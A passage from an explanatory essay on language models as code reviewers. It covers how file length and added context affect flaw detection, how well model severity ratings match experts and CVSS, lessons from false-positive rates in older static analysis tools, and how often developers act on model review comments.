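An experiment that isolates the effect of length has to keep the defect the same and change only what surrounds it. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) did this with 15 real vulnerabilities in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*. They placed each vulnerable block of about 500 characters at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, filling the rest with other code from the same file or repository. They then asked six models to name the vulnerable line.

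The models did worse in longer files, and the position of the flaw mattered more than the length of the file. In the longest files they often missed flaws near the end, and their wrong answers clustered near the beginning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and 25,000 characters is a modest amount of code by current standards, so the lengths at which they struggled are out of date. In a related test, *Trace Gadgets* (2025) asked models to predict a function's output after surrounding it with unrelated functions. Accuracy fell, most of all for smaller models.

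Padding with code adds both length and distraction. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the two by asking small models to find a four-digit number stated once in a long text. With irrelevant filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). With filler that resembled the target sentence, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different number for the same item.

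This conflicts with *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which placed up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts of a problem and the question. On one set of multiple-choice problems, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts exactly in 97% of cases, but its accuracy dropped by 24%. Performance also dropped when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model but kept the distance it created.

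Liu argues that hiding the filler is not a fair test of length, because it creates a gap unlike anything in the model's training. Accuracy on the retrieval task fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden, but did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Blank space also made one of Liu's models worse at multiple-choice questions, however, so length may still interfere with reasoning. Reviewing code requires both retrieval and reasoning. If Liu's result carries over, `can_delete` would be harder to review among twenty similar permission checks than among the same amount of unrelated code.

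Adding context to a real pull request gives mixed results. On 100 pull requests in *SWE-PRBench*, all eight models scored lower when they received surrounding code and test outlines along with the diff. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but the extra material lengthened the prompt only from about 2,000 tokens to 2,500. The version with the most context was also designed to give the changed code only 40% of its space, so part of the change may have been cut to make room.

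In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), one kind of added context lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 74% to 54% but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. But *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that appropriate context significantly improved accuracy across 13 models and 400 pairs of programs. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), some kinds of context raised the number of vulnerabilities that the same model found, and others lowered it. The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length, at least at these lengths.

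Nearly all these experiments measure missed flaws or wrong answers, so they reveal little about false alarms. One exception is *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), in which adding unrelated comments to a function usually raised the vulnerability scores given by four trained detectors. Those detectors are specialised classifiers, and a general language model may not react the same way.

### Human reviewers and large changes

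People also review larger changes less effectively, and a smaller share of their comments on them is useful, according to studies that Yang and colleagues cite. Changes that mix several concerns are harder for people too, as are defects that depend on code elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested whether any feature affected people and agents differently, and they report differences for the type and severity of the bug but not for the size of the change. This doesn't show that size affects both equally, because the benchmark infers what people caught from where each bug came from, rather than having them review the same changes under controlled conditions.

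### Splitting the work

One remedy is to review a large change in pieces. When Sovrano and colleagues split vulnerable files into pieces, recall rose by an average of 37% relative to reviewing whole files. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, GPT-4o found 41% of the flaws instead of 31%. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they use the best piece size for each model and flaw, which ranged from 500 to 6,500 characters. False positives also increased, because the models had to judge many pieces with no flaw in them.

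False objections add up over pieces, just as they do over the places a reviewer inspects in a long change. If each piece has a 5% chance of one and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one over 20 pieces is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep the chance of any false objection at 5% for the whole change, the reviewer would need a false-objection rate of about 0.26% per piece. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the reviewer misunderstands one convention used throughout, fewer changes will be affected but each of those will receive more false objections.

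Splitting a change into pieces can make verdicts on the whole change worse, even if the reviewer judges each piece well. Suppose it rejects 90% of flawed pieces and 5% of sound ones, a *d′* of 2.9. If one rejected piece is enough to reject the whole change, a 20-piece change with one flawed piece is rejected 96% of the time and a sound one 64%, which gives a *d′* of only 1.4 for whole changes. Reviewing the whole change at once may not be better, since a single review of a long change may also raise several false objections. A team would have to measure both methods on changes of the same size to find out which works better.

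Checking each objection before acting on it can filter out many of the false ones. If the check dismissed nine out of ten false objections, the chance of a false objection would fall to 0.5% per piece and to about 10% across 20 pieces. The check would probably dismiss some real defects too.

Splitting a change for review can hide a defect that no single part reveals. Suppose one part makes `is_admin` store the text "yes" or "no", and another adds `or user.is_admin` to `can_delete`. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a user whose field is "no" can delete every document. Each part looks reasonable to a reviewer that sees only that part and assumes the usual meaning of the field. Separating unrelated changes is less risky than cutting a single change at a fixed length, and a reviewer that can open the rest of the repository may notice the conflict.

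Yang and colleagues tested a different division of labour, in which a lead agent chose directions to investigate, gave them to sub-agents and combined their findings. The table shows how many known bugs GPT-5.6-sol named in its top five comments.

| Setup | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs that escaped review | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66% | 49% | $1.77 |
| One agent, comprehensive prompt | 71% | 54% | $1.59 |
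| Lead agent with sub-agents | 62% | 55% | $6.44 |
| Five separate reviews, then combined | 70% | 54% | $9.77 |

Sub-agents found more of the bugs that had escaped review but fewer of the ones people had caught. The average gain was about one point, at 3.6 times the cost. The comprehensive prompt described earlier gained more and cost less. The results cover changes of all sizes, with a median of 189 changed lines, so sub-agents might still be worthwhile on much larger changes.

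Some agents already split the work without being told to. Opus 5 started an average of nine sub-agents per review in Claude Code and none in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. It performed worse in Claude Code, where its costs also rose sharply. The two tools differ in other ways, so the sub-agents may not have caused the weaker performance.

A single agent can also work through a long task in short steps. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, found that GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of 100 bugs when it worked through a command line, usually with fewer than 30,000 tokens in total. It fixed none when it was given 64,000 tokens, including every file it needed, and had to write a patch in one attempt. This is weaker evidence about review. The command line let the model do more than read, and some of the one-attempt patches failed because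 of wrong line numbers, which a reviewer's verdict does not depend on.

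## Severity ratings compared with expert judgement

The reviewer found the hole in `can_delete` but called it "minor", so a pipeline that blocks changes by severity would have let the change through. Such a pipeline needs calibrated labels. Labels on an ordered scale such as minor, major and critical are calibrated when they match an expert's and findings with higher labels do more harm if nobody fixes them.

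Nearly all the evidence is about whether severity ratings match those of experts, rather than whether they predict harm. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published vulnerabilities that it attributes to Anthropic's project. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of them, too few to show whether higher severity labels predict attacks.

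### Agreement, distance and direction

Suppose an expert rates 100 real findings as minor, major or critical, and two reviewers rate the same findings.

| Reviewer's label | Expert: minor (60) | Expert: major (30) | Expert: critical (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** minor | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| **A:** major | 24 | 16 | 1 |
| **A:** critical | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| **B:** minor | 59 | 20 | 3 |
| **B:** major | 1 | 10 | 5 |
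| **B:** critical | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each half of the table is a confusion matrix, which counts how often each pair of labels occurs. Reviewer A agrees with the expert on 55 findings, rates 42 too high and rates 3 too low. Reviewer B agrees on 71, rates 1 too high and rates 28 too low.

Exact agreement treats all mistakes alike, even though calling a minor finding critical is worse than calling it major. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales, gives more weight to larger mistakes. To calculate it, number the levels 0, 1 and 2, square the gap between the two labels for each finding, and add up the squares. Then

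κ = 1 − (observed total / total expected by chance).

The chance total is what the reviewer would get on average by assigning the same number of each label at random. Reviewer A has 39 findings that are off by one level and 6 that are off by two, so its observed total is 39 + 6 × 4 = 63. Its chance total is 124, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Reviewer B's totals are 38 and 74, which also give 0.49.

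The two reviewers' opposite faults therefore show up in the average signed gap, or directional bias, but not in kappa. A's labels are 0.45 of a level too high on average, and B's are 0.30 too low.

Quadratic weights also rely on the convention that all steps on the scale are equally large. Kumar and colleagues, for example, counted a critical finding four times as much as a medium one and eight times as much as a low one when they scored code reviewers.

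### Scoring vulnerabilities from bug-bounty reports

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. An assessor rates eight aspects of a flaw, such as how an attacker reaches it, what privileges the attacker needs and how badly it exposes confidential data. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical.

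Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, had eight models rate the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform where outside researchers report flaws for rewards. They compared the models' ratings with those the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt matched the agreed level for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have matched it for 39.2%.

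The models mostly erred by rating severity too high. Depending on the model and prompt, the score was too high for 45% to 91% of reports and too low for 7% to 48%. With a worked example in the prompt, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low. Seven of the eight models put too many reports in the high class, and one of them put 123 there instead of 77.

Any imprecise rater would overrate some low-severity reports, just as it would overrate some of the weaker conference papers. But these models also rarely used the low label, none more than ten times. Ten low labels assigned at random would include about one that was correct, so even the few that the models assigned carried little information.

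The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. Feng and colleagues argue that the causes of the errors will persist in later models.

### Why the reports push ratings upward

Feng and colleagues trace the inflation to three ways in which models depart from the CVSS rules.

Models rate damage that might follow from a flaw as if the report had shown it. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, for instance to plant login keys. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss "high".

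The models' ratings also conflate the amount of damage with what CVSS calls scope, which records whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged because the same authority governs Word and those files. All eight models rated it as changed, which raises the score.

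When a report lacks information, models rate its severity as if the worst case were true. For example, a report on a flaw in a software library may not mention whether any program passes data from the internet to the vulnerable function. The models' responses often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher severity rating.

A low severity rating is harder to justify than a high one because it requires grounds for ruling out anything worse, while one plausible attack is enough for a high rating. Reports rarely include those grounds, and the researchers who write them usually earn more for reporting more severe flaws.

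This may also explain why some types of vulnerability were harder to rate. Across models and prompts, median accuracy was 63% for access-control flaws but 29% for flaws that let users upload any type of file. An uploaded file can do far more damage if the server runs it than if the server only stores it. Likewise, the severity of a forged request from a server depends on which internal services the request can reach. Most types had between 5 and 18 reports, so small differences in accuracy between them mean little.

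The explanation is based on a close reading of four reports and the Word example. Feng and colleagues did not count how often each mistake occurred across the 240 reports. The agreed labels are also debatable. In a separate test, they used four reports that also have a score in the US National Vulnerability Database. The two published scores differ for three of the four, including a report about changing an account's email address, which has scores of 8.1 and 3.5.

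### Newer models that can inspect the code

Much stronger models have since rated the severity of vulnerabilities they found in open-source code. Anthropic (2026) pays outside security firms to reproduce these findings and rate them again, and publishes a comparison of the firms' ratings with the models'. As of November 2, 2026, the comparison covered 1,868 findings.

| Claude's label | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
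|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's labels match the firms' in 88% of cases, compared with 65% if it had rated everything high. Quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.73. Claude rated 169 findings too high and 56 too low, so the bias is still upward, and the firms agreed with only 56% of its critical ratings. But Claude correctly rated 27 of the 55 low-severity findings as low, far more than the models that worked from bug-bounty reports.

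These figures probably overstate how well Claude rates severity. They cover only findings that Anthropic reported to a project or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to critical and high ones, so a finding that a firm downgraded is less likely to be included. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 assessed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were real and at least high in severity. So 69% of the real ones kept a rating of high or critical, compared with 96% in the November table.

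People who know how the software is deployed lower the ratings further. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on 27 published vulnerabilities, using figures compiled by Echo, a software supply-chain company. Independent scorers and the projects' maintainers found that Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one, and they upheld only one of its eight critical ratings.

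In one of these cases, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running workflows, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (low), because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could reach only workflows they knew about. A reviewer that reads only the source code can easily miss such conditions. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include the CVSS ratings behind each label, so, as VulnCheck points out, outsiders can't tell which part of the assessment is inflated.

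### Serious labels on false findings

A high severity rating does not necessarily mean that a finding is likely to be real. A reviewer that wrongly reports that a function will crash may reasonably rate the crash as critical. A team with too many findings to check may still be tempted to start with those rated most severe.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* shows how much that would help. It had models review texts with planted errors, and the table gives the share of findings that reviewers labelled major or critical.

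| Reviewer | Findings that matched a planted error | Findings that matched none |
|---|---|---|
| Different model from the author | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| Same model as the author | 54.5% | 28.2% |

Checking only the major and critical findings would raise the share of true ones from 28% to 33% when a different model reviews, but it would discard 30% of the true findings. When the author's own model reviews, it would raise the share from 25% to 40% but discard 45% of the true findings. The labels could be somewhat more informative than this, since some unmatched findings may be real.

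*PRISM* seems to suggest the opposite. It compared five paper-reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 conference submissions. Every invented flaw was minor. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws, while the human reviewers found 31%.

A separate model that judged the reviews assigned the severity labels in PRISM, so they aren't the reviewers' own ratings of the flaws they invented. Experts who rated the severity of the same flaws agreed only modestly with this judge (a kappa of 0.33). The list of real flaws also included valid ones from the systems' own reviews, which favours a system that reports many. PRISM therefore doesn't show that a pipeline can rely on a reviewer's "critical" label.

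Usability evaluators often rate severity on Jakob Nielsen's scale, where 0 means no problem at all, 1 is cosmetic, 2 minor, 3 major, and 4 a catastrophe that must be fixed before release. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app to GPT-4 and to five experts per app. The researchers then rated every reported issue themselves.

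They gave 49 issues in the rental app a 0, meaning no problem at all, and 43 of those came from GPT-4. In the language app, 52 of the 55 issues rated 0 came from GPT-4. About a third of all GPT-4's issues were rated 0, compared with about 6% of the experts' issues. One example was that the phone's own Wi-Fi icon might confuse users.

GPT-4 also found more of the real problems than the five experts combined (73% and 77% in the two apps, against 57% and 63%), but it found 9 of the 14 catastrophes while the experts found 10. The prompt probably added to the noise because it required at least two problems for each of ten design principles. The model is also several generations old.

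### Ranking findings within one review

Ranking findings by severity could work better than giving them absolute labels. A reviewer that rates everything one level too high still puts its findings in the right order, and ranking doesn't require deciding where "major" begins. There is some evidence that models rank well. In CRBugBench, most of the bugs agents found were in their top three comments.

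PRISM measured whether reviews put critical flaws before minor ones, on a scale where 1 is the ideal order. All five systems and the human reviewers scored about 0.97, but even poorly ordered reviews score high on this scale. By PRISM's formula, a review with two critical and three minor flaws would score about 0.90 on average if its flaws were in random order, and 0.82 if the critical ones came last.

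Ratings can also change from run to run. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt, Luchs and Nizamani, 2025) had GPT-4o rate 30 websites three times each against Nielsen's ten principles. Two runs gave the same severity in only 56% of cases, although weighted kappa averaged 0.63, so many of the differences were small. These figures measure consistency, not agreement with experts. The security company Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that this newer model changed its severity rankings when given the same prompt again.

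None of these studies compares ranking and labelling on the same findings. Ranking is useful for deciding what to read first, but it isn't enough to decide whether a pipeline should block a change, because the top finding in a review of sound code may be a nitpick.

### What wrong labels do to a gate

Suppose a gate blocks any finding labelled major or critical. In the worked example, the expert gave one of those labels to 40 of the 100 findings. Reviewer A inflates severity, so the gate blocks 68 findings, including 30 minor ones, and lets through 2 of the 40. Reviewer B agrees with the expert more often than A does, but it deflates severity, so the gate blocks only 1 minor finding but lets through 23 of the 40, including 3 that the expert rated critical.

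Inflated labels add up over a change, as false objections do. Reviewer A labels half of all minor findings as major or critical, so if its mistakes are independent, a change with three minor findings has an 87.5% chance of being blocked.

A team can compensate for inflated severity ratings by blocking only findings rated critical. With reviewer A, this reduces needless blocks from 30 to 6 but lets through 19 of the 40 serious findings instead of 2.

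The best severity cutoff for the gate depends on where the labels are wrong. In Anthropic's comparison, most of the inflated ratings label high-severity findings as critical. If the firms' labels are right, a gate that blocks high and critical findings would block 1,430 findings, 57 of them needlessly, and miss 38 that it should block. A gate that blocks only critical findings would block 302, 132 of them needlessly, and miss 19.

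### Remedies for wrong labels

Nielsen's scale has a written definition for every severity level, yet GPT-4o often changed its ratings between runs. CVSS has much more detailed definitions, and models still misapplied them. Neither study compared ratings with and without the definitions, so the definitions may have helped somewhat.

Feng and colleagues rewrote four reports to put the effect the researcher had demonstrated, the ability the attacker gained and the consequences the researcher claimed in separate fields. One report described a flaw that let an attacker change an account's email address without a password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from the original report that the attacker could take over the account, which the researcher had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. It scored the flaw 4.2 from the rewritten version. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the researcher had not claimed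 a takeover, got 2.4, so the score depends heavily on how the fields are worded.

Asking for evidence can also make ratings too low. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored the flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files based on the single file created in the demonstration. A test of `can_delete` might delete only one document, even though the bug lets any user delete all of them. A reviewer should rate what the flaw allows and treat the test as proof that the flaw can be exploited.

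Some CVSS errors were arithmetic. Two models assigned ratings that should produce a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. Having a program calculate the score from the ratings removes this kind of error. Otherwise, asking models to rate each aspect before giving a score helped little, raising GPT-4o's accuracy only from 48.8% to 49.6%.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having a model estimate probabilities for narrower questions, such as whether an attack exposed secrets, and feeding the answers to a CVSS calculator. *AEAS* (2025), which builds its ratings from separate features of a vulnerability, matched expert judgement in 91.3% of 150 cases, compared with 53.3% for CVSS. But the experts saw the scores before judging, which may have influenced them.

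If a reviewer's severity ratings are consistently too high, a team can use past expert ratings to adjust them downward, but only if the original ratings contain useful information. *T-IMPACT* (2026) tried this kind of correction on severity scores for manipulated images and captions. The average error fell from 0.33 to 0.26, mostly because the correction moved scores toward the common middle level. Agreement with human ratings, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, stayed near zero (0.04), though people reached only 0.38 with one another. The average error alone would therefore have given a misleading impression that the ratings had become much better.

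OpenAI reports that the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90% during the test phase of Codex Security, its tool for finding vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), the tool uses information about the surrounding system and validates findings before showing them. This fits with the Temporal case, in which missing context caused the inflation. But a tool that lowered all its severity ratings would also overstate fewer findings, so the result would be more informative with a figure for understated ones.

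Feng and colleagues also let models mark a CVSS rating as undetermined. On all three reports about libraries, both Claude models did this for how an attacker would reach the flaw and what privileges the attacker would need. When they had to guess, they still disagreed with the published labels. A pipeline could apply one fixed rule to such cases or ask the maintainers, who know how people use the library.

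## Why developers abandoned earlier code analysis tools

Developers were ignoring automated findings long before language models reviewed code. Static analysis tools usually look for code that breaks a known rule, such as a function that takes a lock and never releases it. Between 2006 and 2011, Google tried three ways to get its engineers to use one of these tools, FindBugs. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues report in *Tricorder* (2015) that only 35 developers ran it in 2014, 20 of them just once. Google's developers had also largely stopped using two commercial tools, Coverity and Klocwork.

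### When a correct warning counts as false

Tool builders call a warning a false positive if it is wrong, while developers may use the term for any warning they don't want. Google therefore counts "effective false positives", warnings that developers saw but took no useful action on.

A correct warning can be an effective false positive. In 2014 Google added a check for calls that pass too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepts only the placeholder `%s`, but some programmers used other placeholders and thought their arguments matched. About once a week, someone reported that the check was wrong. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the check was right every time, and that the complaints stopped once the message said that only `%s` works.

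A wrong warning can also be useful. If a tool reports a bug that doesn't exist, but the developer makes the suggested change because it improves readability, Google does not count the warning as an effective false positive. Likewise, a false warning that `can_delete` will crash on a document without an owner might prompt someone to add a comment that every document has one.

The two ways of counting can give very different results. During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings and fixed only 640 (16%), although they filed bug reports for 1,746. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix. Coverity (2013) reported a false-positive rate of 9.7% in open-source projects, but developers had fixed only about 22,000 of 47,000 reported errors (*Coverity Scan 2012*, 2013). Unless they fixed the others later, more than half of the warnings were effective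 false positives.

### How many false alarms companies accepted

| Company and setting | Rate | How the company measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverity | Trouble above 30% false, target below 20% | Not stated |
| Google, compiler errors | No effective false positives allowed | Trial runs over existing code |
| Google, comments in code review | Under 10% effective false positives allowed | Hand-checked sample, then clicks |
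| Facebook, Infer in code review | Over 70% of reports fixed | Developers' fixes |
| Facebook, Infer's concurrency reports | About 50% fixed | Developers' fixes |
| Facebook, Zoncolan (security) | About 80% acted on | Fixes and follow-up tasks |

Bessey, Block and colleagues, who developed and sold Coverity, give figures for the tool in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010). They write that more than 30% false positives "easily cause problems", and that they aimed for under 20% for "stable" checkers. They don't explain how they counted false positives. Coverity's customers labeled each warning true or false, and typically called confusing ones false, so any rate based on those labels would count some real errors as false positives.

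These percentages are shares of warnings, not false rejection rates. The reviewer in the first worked example would need a false rejection rate of about 3.8%, down from 10%, to stay within Coverity's 30%, and about 1% to reach Google's 10%.

Google applied its limit through Tricorder, a platform that runs many separate analyzers and posts their findings in code review. Before adding an analyzer, the team ran it on existing code and checked a sample of the warnings by hand. After that, it relied on buttons beside each comment and calculated

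not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks / ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks).

An analyzer with a rate of 10% or more went on probation, and the team could switch it off immediately if the rate exceeded 25%. The platform's overall rate was typically about 5% in late 2014.

This formula doesn't measure effective false positives as Google defines them. It leaves out warnings that developers silently ignore, which Google's definition counts as effective false positives, and warnings that they fix in their own editors. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, most of them on unchanged lines that the review did not display. Developers clicked "please fix" on 716 and "not useful" on 48. The true rate could be well above or below 5%, though Sadowski and colleagues found the clicks a good signal of annoyance.

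The 10% limit has little support. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says in a footnote that its first author chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the limit at other companies. The Tricorder paper cites a Coverity press release for the same limit, but the release gives a measured rate of 9.7%, not a limit.

Facebook made no claim about its false-positive rate, because judging every report on fast-changing code would have taken people too long. Instead, it tracked how often developers acted on reports. About half of Infer's concurrency reports were effective false positives by Google's definition, five times the share Google allows. Developers still said they appreciated these reports, because concurrency errors are hard to debug. They seem to accept more false positives when the real findings are valuable.

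### From wasted checks to an unused tool

Every false alarm takes time to dismiss. Du and colleagues report that manually checking a warning at Tencent takes 10 minutes. At that rate, if 30 of a tool's 100 warnings are false, developers waste five hours on them. Developers who lose time this way begin to doubt later warnings before reading them.

Bessey and colleagues suggest that people dismiss a tool if roughly the first three reports are false. If 30% of warnings are false and they occur independently, about 3% of new users will see three false reports first. That share rises to about 13% when 50% of warnings are false, and to about 34% when 70% are. One absurd false positive can also do lasting damage, because opponents of the tool inside the company will repeat it.

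Once trust is low, developers start dismissing real defects too. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings, of which 20 are false, and developers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the other 80. They will think 40% of the warnings are false. If that makes them more suspicious and they dismiss half of the real ones next time, the apparent rate rises to 60%, although the tool is no worse. Bessey and colleagues saw this cycle start even with real errors that people did not understand. It led them to give up their initial hope of eliminating false positives with better technology.

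Some of the misunderstandings were basic. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. For many years Coverity dropped its checks for concurrency errors, which it could find fairly easily but could not explain to many users. At Google, 75% of the complaints about one analyzer came from developers misreading its wording, and the team resolved them by rewording the text or linking to more documentation.

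*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports similar complaints from 20 developers, all of whom thought the tools were worth using in principle. Nineteen complained about how hard the results were to understand, 17 about customisation, 15 about how the tools fit with their work, and 14 about the output, including false positives and the number of warnings. One recalled a tool with so many warnings that he would look at the list and give up. Many wanted to set a warning aside temporarily, but their tools only let them keep seeing it or turn it off completely.

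Hiding warnings can also hide faults in the tool. Google's C++ style checker was running on Objective-C files by mistake, and Objective-C developers had hidden all its results. The mistake was discovered only after Google removed individual filters and severity ratings and started showing everyone on a project the same warnings.

### Overnight lists and comments at review

Infer's history at Facebook suggests that timing matters as well as accuracy. The tool first ran nightly on the whole Android codebase. Its team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but when they assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, almost nobody acted. When the team ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results in code review, developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues.

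Developers at Facebook explained that to deal with an overnight report, they had to stop their current task and recall old code that might not be theirs. Comments made during code review were about code they were already thinking about.

But timing was not the only difference between Infer's nightly reports and its comments at review. The nightly reports covered old code, while the comments covered only new problems. Old code has already been tested and used, so its remaining bugs may matter less. Developers surveyed by Google considered 74% of the errors flagged during compilation real problems, compared with 21% of the same types of error found in code already checked in. Some of Infer's improvement probably came from reporting on newer code.

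Running code analysis overnight can also work. This was the most common way to use Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Many of these companies recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones.

### How far to trust the old thresholds

Most of this evidence comes from people who built the tools and had reasons to present their choices as sensible. Bessey and colleagues warn about drawing lessons from a single case. When Google replaced FindBugs with Tricorder, it changed the checks, wording, timing and feedback process together, so the platform's success does not show that a 10% limit was necessary. None of these companies randomly assigned similar teams to versions of the same tool with different false-positive rates to see which teams stopped using it.

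The interviews are more independent, although one of the four researchers worked at Google. They record what developers said about tools, but not when those developers stopped using them. Sixteen of the 20 developers worked at one large company, and all 20 had already used such tools. The developers complained more about understanding and customising results than about output, so a low false-positive rate might not have been enough to keep them using the tools.

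*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed developers at Microsoft. According to the summary in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), the developers would accept some missed bugs in return for far fewer false positives. Coverity made the same choice when it had to choose between the two. This supports aiming for high precision but doesn't establish a specific target.

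Recent work repeats the old complaint about false positives but doesn't test the thresholds. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found that more than two thirds of the papers it reviewed mention false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common complaint. This is a count of papers, so it doesn't show how many developers abandoned tools because of false positives. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that only 43 papers reported precision.

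Developers may also have become more tolerant of false positives. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalled that researchers once assumed nobody would use a tool that produced many of them, but thought that some groups of developers had since come to accept high rates. Sonar, which sells the analysis tool SonarQube, reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% for 2025, but this covers only issues on which users gave feedback and so excludes warnings that everyone ignored.

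### What carries over to model reviewers

Linux kernel developers have argued about whether Coverity's thresholds apply to a model reviewer. pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, says they do, because a developer has to read, investigate and dismiss a false report whatever tool produced it. Another developer, pbonzini, replied that a higher rate of false reports is acceptable from a tool that can look up related code and interpret variable names. Facebook's experience with concurrency reports gives pbonzini's view some support, provided the extra findings are valuable. All seven models tested on MCR-Bench had false-report rates above Coverity's danger level, at least when measured against the benchmark's incomplete list of defects.

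A language model can explain a concurrency error in terms of the code at hand and answer questions about it, so developers may dismiss fewer real defects than they did with older tools. But it can explain an imaginary defect just as well. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, worries that "overly convincing false positives" will lead developers to add bugs to correct code. People usually assumed that a false alarm from an older tool wasted time but left the code unchanged.

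Effective false positives also become a poor measure if a coding agent receives the findings. An agent that obeys every comment will act on hallucinated objections too, so the count of ignored comments would be zero. Someone still has to judge whether the changes were useful.

Model reviewers also vary from run to run, and Coverity's customers strongly disliked such variation in its results. They wanted the same results even after changing their code or upgrading the tool. Coverity tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per release, banned randomness from its analysis, and automatically reapplied users' "true" and "false" labels when an old warning came back. If a model reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting a given bug on each run, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of two independent runs will report it. A model reviewer may also repeat a dismissed objection in different words,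 so a list of ignored warnings would have to match findings by meaning.

Switching off a bad rule is the hardest remedy to copy in language-model reviewers. Suppose a static analysis tool gives 100 warnings. One rule produces 40 of them, of which 30 are false, and the other rules produce 60, of which 3 are false. Switching off the one rule cuts the share of false warnings from 33% to 5% but loses 10 real warnings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that toolmakers publish a false-positive rate for every rule so that users can switch off the bad ones.

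A model reviewer has no such list of rules. A team can tell it to stop reporting crashes from missing values, but the earlier experiments showed that changing a prompt can make a reviewer more or less strict in unexpected ways. It may be safer to sort findings by type after the review, measure how often each type is right, and hold back the least accurate types. Facebook did something similar with Zoncolan's categories of security warning. The most reliable went straight to the developer who wrote the change, less certain ones went to a security engineer on call, and the rest stayed on a list for security specialists. Sorting a model reviewer's findings can also go wrong, and a real defect may end up in a type that the team has stopped showing.

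## What developers do with comments from model reviewers

Researchers now track how often developers act on comments from model reviewers, just as companies tracked how often developers fixed what older analysis tools reported. Published rates range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because each study defines "acting on a comment" differently.

### Changes to the code after a comment

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) looked for later code changes that did what a comment asked. They studied four review tools that GitHub runs automatically when someone opens or updates a pull request. The tools had written 4,486 comments in 51 repositories, and people had written 1,166 in the same repositories over the same periods. They used one model to check whether each comment made a specific, actionable point, and another to check whether later changes addressed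 it. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the models identified the addressed ones with about 91% accuracy.

| Source of comments | Share of all comments addressed | Share of specific comments addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 19.2% | 25.7% |
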